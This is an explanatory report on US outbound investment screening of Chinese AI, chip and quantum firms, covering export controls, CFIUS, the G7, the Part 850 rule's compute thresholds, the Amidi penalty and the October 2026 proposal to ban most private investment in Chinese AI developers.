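# Investment screening and G7 coordination as limits on AI technology transfer

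## How AI capability crosses borders and which laws apply

Outbound investment screening means that a government requires its country's investors to report certain foreign investments, reviews those investments, or forbids them. Since January 2025, the United States has screened American investments in Chinese firms that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. The programme's stated purpose is to keep American investors from strengthening China's military. Other members of the G7, an informal group of seven rich democracies, have considered similar measures, and the group has tried to coordinate them.

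Screening of this kind is one of several limits on technology transfer, the movement of technical capability from one country to another by sale, investment, hiring, publication, licensing or theft. Two older limits, export controls and inbound screening, matter just as much. Export controls ban sending specified goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons, or require a licence to do so. Inbound screening is government review of foreign investments in domestic firms.

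### The routes, as one start-up might try them

A hypothetical start-up in Hangzhou is building an AI model to analyze satellite and drone images and hopes to sell it to the Chinese armed forces. It looks to the United States for the computing power, skilled people and money it needs, and for a good model to start from.

The start-up first tries to buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to China, and similar controls cover chip design software and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Buying through a subsidiary in Singapore would not help, because since November 2023 the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)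 repeated this in its May guidance. Some sales do go through. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The start-up could also rent computing power. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how a Chinese company that may not buy a leading Nvidia processor could still pay for time on one in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim final rule against this, skipping the usual round of public comment. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts chip shipments to data centres in the more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires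 new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. The bureau said it aimed to stop firms from getting round the chip rules "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026). The rule works through chip sales by requiring exporters and data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers, so much depends on how well they check.

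A finished model would save the start-up a great deal of training. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model and adapt it. A customer with remote access sends requests to a model on the owner's servers and never holds the weights. Export law controls models less tightly than chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule set safety and security conditions on foreign access to the most advanced American models and the large chip clusters that train them. Four months later the department announced that it would not enforce some of the new requirements. Chip licences now provide some control over models. Under the January 2026 policy, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light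 for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the bureau lists of intended remote users in China and seven other places, and must verify limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights. None of these controls apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the start-up can use one of those.

Suppose it then finds a small company in Texas whose software does most of what it wants, and offers to buy it. Inbound screening covers this kind of purchase. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of several government departments, can review the deal, and the president can block it on national security grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018 strengthened the committee's review of foreign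 investments in firms with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and of certain property deals.

Hiring and joint research are subject to looser rules. Since October 2022, the export rules have required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China. The rules also restrict work that serves military intelligence, which could affect an American engineer who joins the start-up, depending on who its customers are. Export control also applies to any controlled technical data the engineer brings along, and American law treats the release of such data to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Visa rules decide which foreign students and researchers may enter the country. Published research is not subject to export control, so the start-up's staff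 can write and publish a paper with an American university without a licence, although the university may have to meet conditions on research security, which is meant to keep research from being misused, stolen or covertly steered by foreign states.

Finally, a venture capital firm in California puts $30 million into the start-up. One of its partners joins the board, recruits an experienced head of operations, and introduces the founders to customers and other investors. Before January 2025, the firm could do all this without telling any American authority, unless the start-up's work served military intelligence. No chip, program or controlled document left the United States, so export control did not apply. The start-up bought nothing in America, so CFIUS had no transaction to review. The United States did ban Americans from buying into certain Chinese military-industrial companies, but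 Kilcrease (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* that the ban covered only companies with publicly listed shares. Young firms raising venture capital seldom have listed shares.

The same gap existed for chips. Martin Chorzempa pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Outbound Investment Controls* that an American could not send China an advanced semiconductor, or the software and equipment to make one, but could invest in Chinese companies that were trying to make them. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that CFIUS did not review joint ventures or "greenfield" projects, in which a firm builds a new business from scratch, so these were part of the gap too. An American company could open a laboratory with the Hangzhou start-up and would need a licence only for the controlled technology it sent there.

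Under the current rule, the Californian investor may have to report the deal or abandon it, depending on what the start-up's model is for and how much computation went into training it.

### The official rationale

The American government argues that its country's investors often bring foreign firms more than money. *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023), the executive order that founded the programme, listed the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment: standing and prominence, managerial assistance, investment and talent networks, market access, and easier access to further financing. On this view, having a well-known American fund as a shareholder helps a firm attract more investors and good engineers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National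 Security Technologies and Products* (2024) concluded that American investments are often worth more than their capital alone. In The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), officials said that export controls "don't cover investments abroad" that help a rival develop its own sensitive technologies. They did not want to cover passive investments, such as shares bought on a stock exchange, because these are less likely to bring the recipient anything beyond money.

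Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the Senate the example of a plant that makes high-quality chips at a competitive price. Such a plant needs technical knowledge, which export controls can cover. Its operators must also manage complex supply chains, keep a skilled workforce and find a commercial strategy that works in a harsh market, and few companies anywhere can do all of this. Kilcrease thinks export controls are not suited to such management expertise and never will be.

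William Reinsch had argued the opposite in *Controlling Investment* (2021), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. In July 2021 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the administration was looking at investment flows that could circumvent "the spirit of export controls". Reinsch took this wording as an admission that the investments did not circumvent the controls themselves. A firm that builds a plant in China already needs a licence for any controlled technology it transfers there, so a second system would duplicate export controls. Reinsch also expected an unclear definition of national security to lead nervous investors to swamp the government with reports of harmless deals and cautious ones to stop investing.

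The two agree about what export control covers but disagree about whether the rest, management skill and contacts, matters enough to national security to justify a new set of rules. That is an empirical question, but the order relies on a finding by the president and provides no data.

The Treasury's rule restricts the intangible benefits only indirectly. One commenter objected that the emergency powers behind the rule do not allow the government to restrict the sharing of information. The Treasury replied that granting access to expertise or professional networks is not a covered transaction. Under this rule, the Californian partner who may not invest in the start-up may still advise its founders and introduce them to people. The rule is based on the assumption that such help mostly comes with an investment, which seems plausible for venture capital, where investors work for a share of the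 gains.

Under President Trump, the White House (2025) repeated the rationale first set out by the Biden administration in a memorandum on investment policy, and applied it to Chinese firms whose securities Americans buy on public exchanges. Biden's officials had meant to exempt such holdings.

### From a dropped clause to Executive Order 14105

Congress first considered the idea while rewriting the CFIUS law. The 2017 drafts of FIRRMA, quoted by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, would have let the committee review cases in which an American critical technology company contributed intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person through an arrangement such as a joint venture. Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018) reports that a revised Senate draft removed the provision in May 2018 and substituted a new export control process for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies. Accounts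 of the reason differ somewhat. The Congressional Research Service mentions business pressure and other policy considerations. Reinsch says Congress thought that the technology mattered more than the money and that a licensing system for technology already existed.

The proposal soon came back in a broader form. Rhodium Group's *An Outbound Investment Screening* (January 2022) described the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act as the leading plan. By then, critics of American investment in China worried not only about technology but also that companies were moving critical production abroad and that the government was losing track of supply chains. The bill called for case-by-case review of investments, and some called it a "reverse CFIUS".

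It did not pass. *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes what happened next. Congress rejected an outbound mechanism for the CHIPS Act of 2022, the law that subsidises American chip factories. That December it encouraged the Commerce and Treasury departments to consider a programme and asked them to report on what one would need. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to attach a narrower bill, by Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn, to the annual defence bill. It only required investors to notify the government. The House had no equivalent in its own defence bill.

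Two weeks later, on 9 August 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, so Biden did not have to wait for Congress. It names three sectors (semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI) and one country of concern, China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It instructed the Treasury to prohibit investments that pose a particularly acute threat and to require notification of others. It does not address supply chains, one of the main worries of 2022. The term "screening" fits the US system only loosely, because the Treasury did not plan to review deals case by case. Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither.

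The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, and Congress gave the programme a basis in statute in December 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would replace the rule with a broader one. The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December 2026.

American investors supplied only about five per cent of all foreign investment in China in 2021 and 2022, according to the journal's note, which concludes that the programme can reach its goals only as part of a coordinated multinational effort. The Biden administration shared this concern and raised it with its allies, including the other G7 members.

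### What the G7 is

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Six of them first met in 1975, after the oil crisis, to discuss economic policy, and Canada joined a year later. The European Union takes part through the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission but never holds the G7 presidency. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)* calls it a "non-enumerated" member. The Council on Foreign Relations guide *What Does the G7 Do?* puts the seven countries' share of the world economy in 2025 at about 45 per cent.

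The G7 presidency passes to a different government each year. Canada held it in 2025, France holds it in 2026, and the United States will hold it in 2027. The presiding government sets the agenda, hosts the summit and provides the resources for the year's work. The leaders' personal envoys, called "sherpas", negotiate texts in advance. The group has no treaty and, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), no legal existence or permanent secretariat.

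A G7 commitment is a political promise. A government that agrees at a summit to control outbound investment must still pass the law at home, and the group cannot penalise one that fails to. G7 initiatives can still last. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, began as one. But agreement has become harder to reach. The 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a joint communiqué, and the leaders instead issued separate statements on single subjects.

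G7 leaders discussed outbound investment at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, three months before Biden's order. Their statement, G7 (2023), recognised that measures against the risks of outbound investment "could be important to complement" export controls and inbound screening. The sentence committed no member to adopting such a measure, though American officials cited it that August as a sign of unity.

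## The American outbound investment rule in force since January 2025

Lawyers usually call the Treasury's rule Part 850, after its place in Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The December 2025 statute left it in place for the time being. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the new regulations that Congress wants. Under the October 2026 proposal, Part 850 would continue to govern deals made while it was in force.

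The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) requires investors to assess their own deals. An investor has to establish whether the rule applies to it, whether the company it wants to invest in is a covered foreign person, whether the rule covers this kind of deal, and whether an exception applies. If the deal is covered and no exception applies, the company's technology determines whether the deal is a notifiable transaction, which the investor may make but must report, or a prohibited one. The Californian venture capital firm that wants to put $30 million into the Hangzhou start-up would have to make these checks before signing.

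### Who has to follow the rule

The rule applies to US persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American living in Shanghai is therefore a US person, and so is a Chinese citizen who invests while in San Francisco.

A foreign subsidiary, which the rule calls a "controlled foreign entity", is not a US person, but its American parent is responsible for it under the rule. A US person counts as the parent if it holds more than half of the subsidiary's votes or of the voting power on its board, is its general partner or managing member, or, where the subsidiary is an investment fund, is its investment adviser.

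A company can be a controlled foreign entity through indirect ownership. Suppose an American company owns 60 per cent of a company in Singapore, which owns 55 per cent of a fund manager in Shanghai. Because the Singapore company is a subsidiary, its whole 55 per cent counts as the American company's, rather than the 33 per cent given by multiplying the two shares, and the fund manager is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company owned only 40 per cent of the Singapore company, the shares would be multiplied, and the resulting 22 per cent would be too small to make the fund manager a controlled foreign entity.

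A U.S. parent must report any notifiable transaction by a foreign entity it controls and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. If a prohibited transaction happens anyway, the U.S. Treasury considers whether the parent already had a compliance agreement with the subsidiary, had used its rights as a shareholder, had trained staff, and had checked that its internal controls worked.

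The rule also restricts Americans who work for foreign investors. An American partner at a fund in Singapore, for example, may not approve or direct an investment that would be prohibited for a US person. The partner can avoid a violation by making no recommendation, not working on the deal documents and staying out of the negotiations, and the fund may then go ahead with the investment.

### Which companies count as covered foreign persons

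A covered foreign person usually has a tie to China and works on a listed technology. A company has such a tie if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, or is organised under Chinese law. It also has one if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its votes, board voting power or equity. Even a software company in Delaware counts as Chinese for this purpose if Chinese citizens who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States own half of its shares.

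The rule also reaches some companies that have no such tie themselves but depend on a Chinese firm that does covered work. A company qualifies if it has shares, voting rights, a board seat or contractual control in the Chinese firm, and if more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or goes through that firm. A holding company in the Cayman Islands that spends most of its operating budget through a laboratory in Beijing would qualify. Without this provision, investors could avoid the rule by investing in the holding company instead of the laboratory.

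For AI, the rule's coverage depends heavily on the word "develop", which the U.S. Treasury defines to include design, substantive modification, and the building and testing of prototypes. A Chinese company that runs another company's model inside its own product may not be developing an AI system under this definition. This mattered when the American venture firm Benchmark invested in the company behind Manus, an AI agent that relied on other companies' models.

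Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model for a particular task. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use does not become a covered foreign person for that reason alone. This exception does not apply if the internal use is military work, government intelligence, mass surveillance, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots. It also does not apply to the Hangzhou start-up, which may well begin with an open-weight model but intends to sell the result. The rule does not define how much a company must change a model before the modification is "substantive".

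### Which deals the rule covers, and the exceptions

Part 850 covers six kinds of deal with a covered foreign person:

- buying shares, or an interest that can turn into shares, such as a convertible loan;
- making a loan that brings a share of the profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar powers that lenders do not normally have;
- converting an interest into shares, if the investor acquired that interest on or after 2 January 2025;
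- acquiring, leasing or developing land, operations or other assets in China in order to start covered work there;
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, that will do covered work;
- buying a limited partner's stake in a foreign investment fund that is likely to invest in Chinese chips, quantum technology or AI, if the fund then makes a covered investment.

The rule therefore closes the gap that CFIUS and export controls had left for joint ventures and greenfield projects. It does not cover ordinary bank loans. A bank that takes shares as security for a loan has not bought them, but if it seizes them after a default, it may have made a covered transaction. A convertible loan can count as a covered transaction twice, first when the investor makes the loan and again when the loan converts into shares.

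The tests apply to new deals. An American fund that bought into a Chinese AI company in 2022 may keep its shares regardless of what the company has since begun to build, but the fund has to apply the tests if it invests more.

The Congressional Research Service lists the main exceptions. Investors may buy publicly traded securities. They may also invest up to $2 million in a venture capital, private equity or other fund as limited partners, who supply money but normally do not run the fund. They may invest more if they obtain certain contractual assurances. Other exceptions cover some transactions between an American parent and its foreign subsidiaries, shares that employees receive as pay, and some deals in third countries. The Treasury Department also exempts certain investments in index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. Under the 2024 draft, an investor lost these exceptions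 if it obtained rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder, such as a seat on the board.

These exceptions follow from the theory that expertise and contacts are the dangerous part of an investment. One odd result is that an American may be able to buy $50 million of shares in a listed Chinese AI company without telling the Treasury, but may have to report buying $50,000 of shares in an unlisted one. The definition of a covered transaction has no minimum size, though Congress has since told the Treasury to set one in the new regulations.

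None of the main exceptions applies, because the Hangzhou start-up has no listed shares and the Californian firm wants to invest in it directly. The Treasury Secretary can also exempt an individual transaction that is in the national interest, which is the only decision the government makes case by case under the rule.

### Notifiable and prohibited technologies

For semiconductors, the rule bans investment in advanced work and makes other investment notifiable. The ban covers companies that make chip design software, equipment for producing chips in volume, or supercomputers above a set capacity. It also covers companies that design chips reaching the performance limits in the export controls, or that package chips with advanced techniques. In fabrication, it applies to makers of logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or smaller, flash memory with at least 128 layers, working memory (DRAM) at 18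 nanometres or less, and a few special kinds of chip, such as those with graphene transistors. Investment in a company that designs, fabricates or packages only chips outside these bans is notifiable. Quantum technology has no notifiable category. The rule prohibits investment in developers of quantum computers, in producers of critical components for them, such as dilution refrigerators, and in certain makers of quantum sensors and networks, but it does not cover other quantum companies.

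The U.S. Treasury applies tests to AI systems based on their intended use and on their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The rule covers a system that meets any one of these tests.

| What the investor must check | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The system is designed for such a use | The system is designed exclusively for such a use, or its developer intends it for one |
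| Cybersecurity applications, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robotic systems | The developer intends the system for any of these | No separate ban |
| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Training compute, using primarily biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |
| Developer's status | No separate test | The developer does any notifiable work and is on one of several government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List |

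Military use includes target identification, weapons design, combat simulation and military logistics. Government intelligence and surveillance use includes image recognition, location tracking and the mining of text, audio or video. Biological sequence data would include DNA and protein sequences.

Notifiable military systems are hard to distinguish from prohibited ones. An investment is prohibited if the developer intends its system for military use, so the notifiable category seems to cover only systems that are designed to serve a military purpose among others but that the developer does not intend for military use. One example might be a drone navigation system that works equally well for farmers and soldiers, if its maker sells it only to farmers. An investor cannot tell from the software which category applies and has to find out what the developer plans.

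If a Californian firm wants to invest in a Hangzhou start-up that hopes to sell its image analysis model to the Chinese armed forces, the rule prohibits the investment, however little compute was used to train the model. If the start-up planned to sell to farmers and insurers instead, the rule's treatment of the investment could depend on the amount of compute.

### Working out a model's training compute

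The definition includes no method of counting operations, and an outside investor will seldom have a developer's full records. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of the model's parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which it trains. Computing a prediction for one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change afterwards takes about four more.

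DeepSeek, an AI company that is itself in Hangzhou, published the figures for DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model it released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about 33 times the notification threshold and about a third of the general threshold for a ban. On compute alone, an American investment in the model's developer would be notifiable but not prohibited. The figure leaves out failed runs and any training after the main run, but even twice the total would be below 10^25. If the same compute had been spent mainly on protein sequences, the investment would be prohibited, because the threshold for biological models is ten times lower.

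DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The rule counts the operations that training used, so the formula should use 37 billion. Using all 671 billion is an easy mistake, and it gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for a ban.

The lower threshold covers much smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, roughly three times what DeepSeek used.

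The count is less certain when a company fine-tunes an existing model. If the Hangzhou start-up adapted DeepSeek-V3 for sale, its own training run might use only a tiny fraction of 10^23 operations, but the system it sold would also be the product of DeepSeek's earlier training. The rule refers to the compute used to train the system and doesn't limit this to the company's own share, so a cautious investor would include DeepSeek's operations and report the deal.

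Compute was an attractive test because an investor can ask for a specific number, whereas "advanced AI" is vague. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since a developer with better methods or data may get a more capable model from the same number of operations. The rule requires the Treasury to reassess the thresholds periodically, and the October 2026 proposal would replace them.

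### What investors must find out, and when they must report

An investor breaks most of these rules only if it knew the relevant facts, but the U.S. Treasury's definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is very probably true and having had reason to know it. An investor that failed to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal may therefore be liable for facts it never learned.

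The Californian firm would have to ask the start-up what its model is for, who the likely customers are and how much compute it used. It should also check public information and commercial databases, seek any available non-public information, and try to get a contractual promise that the answers are true. If the founders avoid a question about military customers or refuse to put their answer in the contract, the Treasury would treat this as a warning sign. Deliberately not asking would also count against the firm.

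This standard works fairly well against investors who avoid learning the facts, but less well against a company that lies convincingly. If the founders show the firm a plausible list of farming customers and conceal their talks with the army, the firm may make an otherwise prohibited investment without violating the rule.

If the firm learns after the deal of a fact that would have made it covered, whether notifiable or prohibited, it must also notify the Treasury within 30 days. Reporting does not give the firm immunity, because the Treasury may still conclude that the firm knew the fact at the time of the deal.

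An investor must file notice of an ordinary notifiable transaction no later than 30 days after completion. It does not need permission to complete the deal. The notice describes the parties, the commercial reasons for the deal, its structure and value, the company's covered work, and the known uses and users of its products. The chief executive or another authorised person must certify that the information is accurate, and false statements carry criminal penalties.

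The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives general guidance, but investors still have to apply it to their own deals.

Before the rule took effect, the U.S. Department of the Treasury estimated that compliance would take up to 100 hours per transaction: 10 to understand the rule, up to 40 for additional research and record-keeping, and 50 to prepare and file a notice. At its assumed hourly rates, each notifiable deal would cost between about $13,000 and $29,000. One commenter thought the true impact would be at least ten times greater. The Treasury rejected that figure for lack of evidence and noted that investors already examine companies before investing. It estimated the total cost to all investors at between $4.2 million and $9.2 million a year.

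Those amounts are small for a $30 million investment but not for a very small one, such as the investment that led to the first penalty.

### Penalties and the Amidi case

The U.S. Treasury can impose civil penalties and use its emergency powers to cancel a prohibited transaction or force the investor to sell. FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance* gives the maximum civil penalty as roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount rises with inflation, and PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) puts it at $377,700 for 2025. The Treasury can refer wilful violations to the Attorney General. A court can then impose a fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison.

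The Treasury issued its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). It penalised Amidi, LLC, the American parent company of the organisation behind the start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private company in Shanghai that develops AI and robotics. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), which relays the Treasury's announcement, dates the investment to 19 April 2025. Amidi did not report it by 19 May, as the rule required.

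The fund was Chinese, but it was Amidi's controlled foreign entity, so Amidi had to file. The investment was legal, but Amidi violated the rule by failing to report it. The announcement describes Noematrix's field as "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. The deal was therefore probably notifiable under the test for systems that control robots, which has no compute threshold.

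The $200,000 fine was more than twice the investment. Twice the value of the deal was about $185,000, so the fixed maximum set the limit, and the fine was a little over half of the 2025 maximum. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *美, 중국 AI 기업 투자 미신고 자국 기업에 벌금 20만달러* that the Treasury did not disclose how it set the amount. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* lists the factors that the department considers in setting penalties, and the department gives credit to investors who report their own violations. Amidi may not have received this credit, because the Treasury found the investment through its own market monitoring.

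A single case is limited evidence. A fine of this size for a missed form shows other investors that small deals matter, and the case shows that the Treasury can sometimes find a small private investment that nobody has reported. It does not show how many others the Treasury has missed. The department has announced no penalty for a prohibited investment.

### How many investors have reported

In October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury said it had received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors, and concerned semiconductors and AI. The department said it was also watching investments that were unreported or possibly prohibited, but did not say how many there were.

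One hundred notices in 21 months is about 57 a year. The U.S. Department of the Treasury had expected more activity. Using data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, it found that American investors made about 106 investments a year in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum technology between 2021 and 2023. The Treasury treated this as a minimum because such databases miss deals, and it used 318 a year to calculate costs. It assumed that all 318 would be notifiable, though it knew this was too high.

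The notifications alone do not show how much of the shortfall comes from non-compliance, because it could have other causes. PitchBook defines an AI company more broadly than the rule does, and many small AI firms train no model above 10^23 operations and serve none of the listed uses. Some deals in the old data would now be prohibited, and investors do not file notices for deals they abandon. Other investors may have left the Chinese market for different reasons.

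### Self-assessment or case-by-case review

Some members of Congress had instead wanted a "reverse CFIUS," in which officials would examine each deal before it closed. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American business groups have supported the Treasury's narrower approach.

One argument for self-assessment is that it is faster than government approval. Start-ups often need money within weeks, and a Chinese company that has to wait for officials in Washington may choose an investor from another country. Commenters on the 2024 draft worried that even the research the rule requires would slow deals. Fixed tests also let lawyers advise a client without guessing what officials will think of a particular company. William Reinsch feared that uncertain investors would flood the government with harmless cases, a risk that would be greater if they needed its approval.

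The number of notices weakens that last argument. Fifty-seven a year would not overwhelm an agency, although a review system might attract many more filings from investors who wanted official approval as a precaution. Funding may not be the obstacle either. According to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*, Congress authorised $150 million a year for the programme in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. In 2024 the Treasury had expected to spend $4 million to $8 million to set up its computer systems and less than $2 million on staff in the first year.

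A more serious weakness of self-assessment is that it produces unreliable and incomplete information. The investor depends on what the Chinese company tells it about customers and compute, and the Treasury depends mostly on what the investor reports. If the investor wrongly concludes that a deal is outside the rule, it files nothing, and the government may never hear of the deal. Market databases and the Treasury's tip line can fill some of the gap, but early investments in private companies are often secret. No one has to report a deal that the ban stopped, so the government cannot count the investments the rule has prevented.

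An investor can file a notice a month after investing, by which time the American partner may already have joined the board and begun to recruit staff. The Treasury's power to cancel deals applies to prohibited transactions, so the notice for a notifiable one mainly adds to what the government knows. If officials reviewed deals in advance, they could set conditions, such as letting the Californian firm invest only if it gave up its board seat. Part 850 also does not require officials to consider whether an investor would bring useful expertise, so a well-connected venture capital firm and a wealthy individual who gives the company no help face the same tests if they buy the same shares.

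A review board would also have to rely on a company in Hangzhou to describe its customers and training runs truthfully, and the company might be even less willing to give those details to an American agency than to an investor. Review would help most with deals where the facts are clear and the risk depends on who is investing. When it is unclear what the Chinese company is really building, officials with access to intelligence might do somewhat better than a venture capital firm, but only if they heard about the deal in time.

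## The 2025 statute and the October 2026 proposal to ban investment in Chinese AI

Under Part 850, the Hangzhou start-up can still raise American money if it sells its image analysis only to farmers and insurers and stays below the compute threshold for a ban. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to end this, using a statute that Congress passed in December 2025. Under the proposal, Americans could make almost no private investments in a Chinese company that develops AI, whatever the AI does and however little compute went into it.

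### What Congress put into law

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, it adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. HSF Kramer points out that Congress has now expressly authorised the programme, so a president can no longer end it by revoking Biden's order. Covington (2025) called the act a modest expansion of the existing rule and saw a bipartisan consensus behind it.

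Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. It also added Venezuela, but only while the country remained under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The Treasury's proposed list consists of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026), an article in a trade publication on brain-computer interfaces. The Treasury probably left Venezuela out because American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

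The four new countries matter less than China because American sanctions already block most investment in the four. Russia could become an exception. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that President Trump had waived sanctions on Russia days before the proposal, after a deal over diesel. If Washington lifted more sanctions, the outbound rule would still restrict investment in Russian technology companies.

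The act covers five sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, AI, quantum information, high-performance computing, and hypersonic systems. The Treasury Secretary can add other technologies that enable a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. The Secretary also sets the technical parameters that determine whether a technology is notifiable or prohibited. Congress therefore gave the Treasury broad discretion over how much Chinese AI the ban covers.

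Investors would also be able to ask the Treasury in confidence about a planned deal. The feedback would be non-binding, according to the Treasury's announcement, relayed in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), so a reassuring answer would give an investor some evidence of good faith but no guarantee. The process would bring the American system slightly closer to the case-by-case review that some members of Congress had wanted, although investors could still close a deal without asking.

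According to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*, Congress gave the Treasury 450 days from enactment to issue the new regulations, so the deadline is 13 March 2027. Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, which leaves officials 96 days to read them and finish the text. As of early December 2026, the Treasury had not issued the final rule, which will set its own effective date.

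### How the proposal differs from the rule in force

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026. It would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851 and call AI systems "super intelligence systems", or SI systems, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The word "super" sets no minimum level of ability. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

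| | Rule in force (Part 850) | Proposal (Part 851) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of concern | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| AI developers | Intended use, training compute and government lists determine whether a deal is notifiable, prohibited or neither | Prohibited if the company develops any SI system |
| Ties to a country of concern | Headquarters, principal place of business, place of organisation, government control, or at least half of votes, board power or equity | Also "control or direction" by a person from that country, by contract or otherwise; principal place of business includes the place of a company's main activities |
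| Listed companies | A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on one of several lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List | The Pentagon's 1260H list and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies also count |
| American executives at foreign firms | Must stay out of deals that would be prohibited for a US person | Must also report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct |
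| Minimum size | None | $50,000 for notifiable deals; none for prohibited ones |
| Advice on a planned deal | General guidance | Non-binding feedback on request |

The proposal would also cover hypersonic systems and much of biotechnology, and would ban investment in more kinds of chip hardware, including high-bandwidth memory and optical components for AI data centres.

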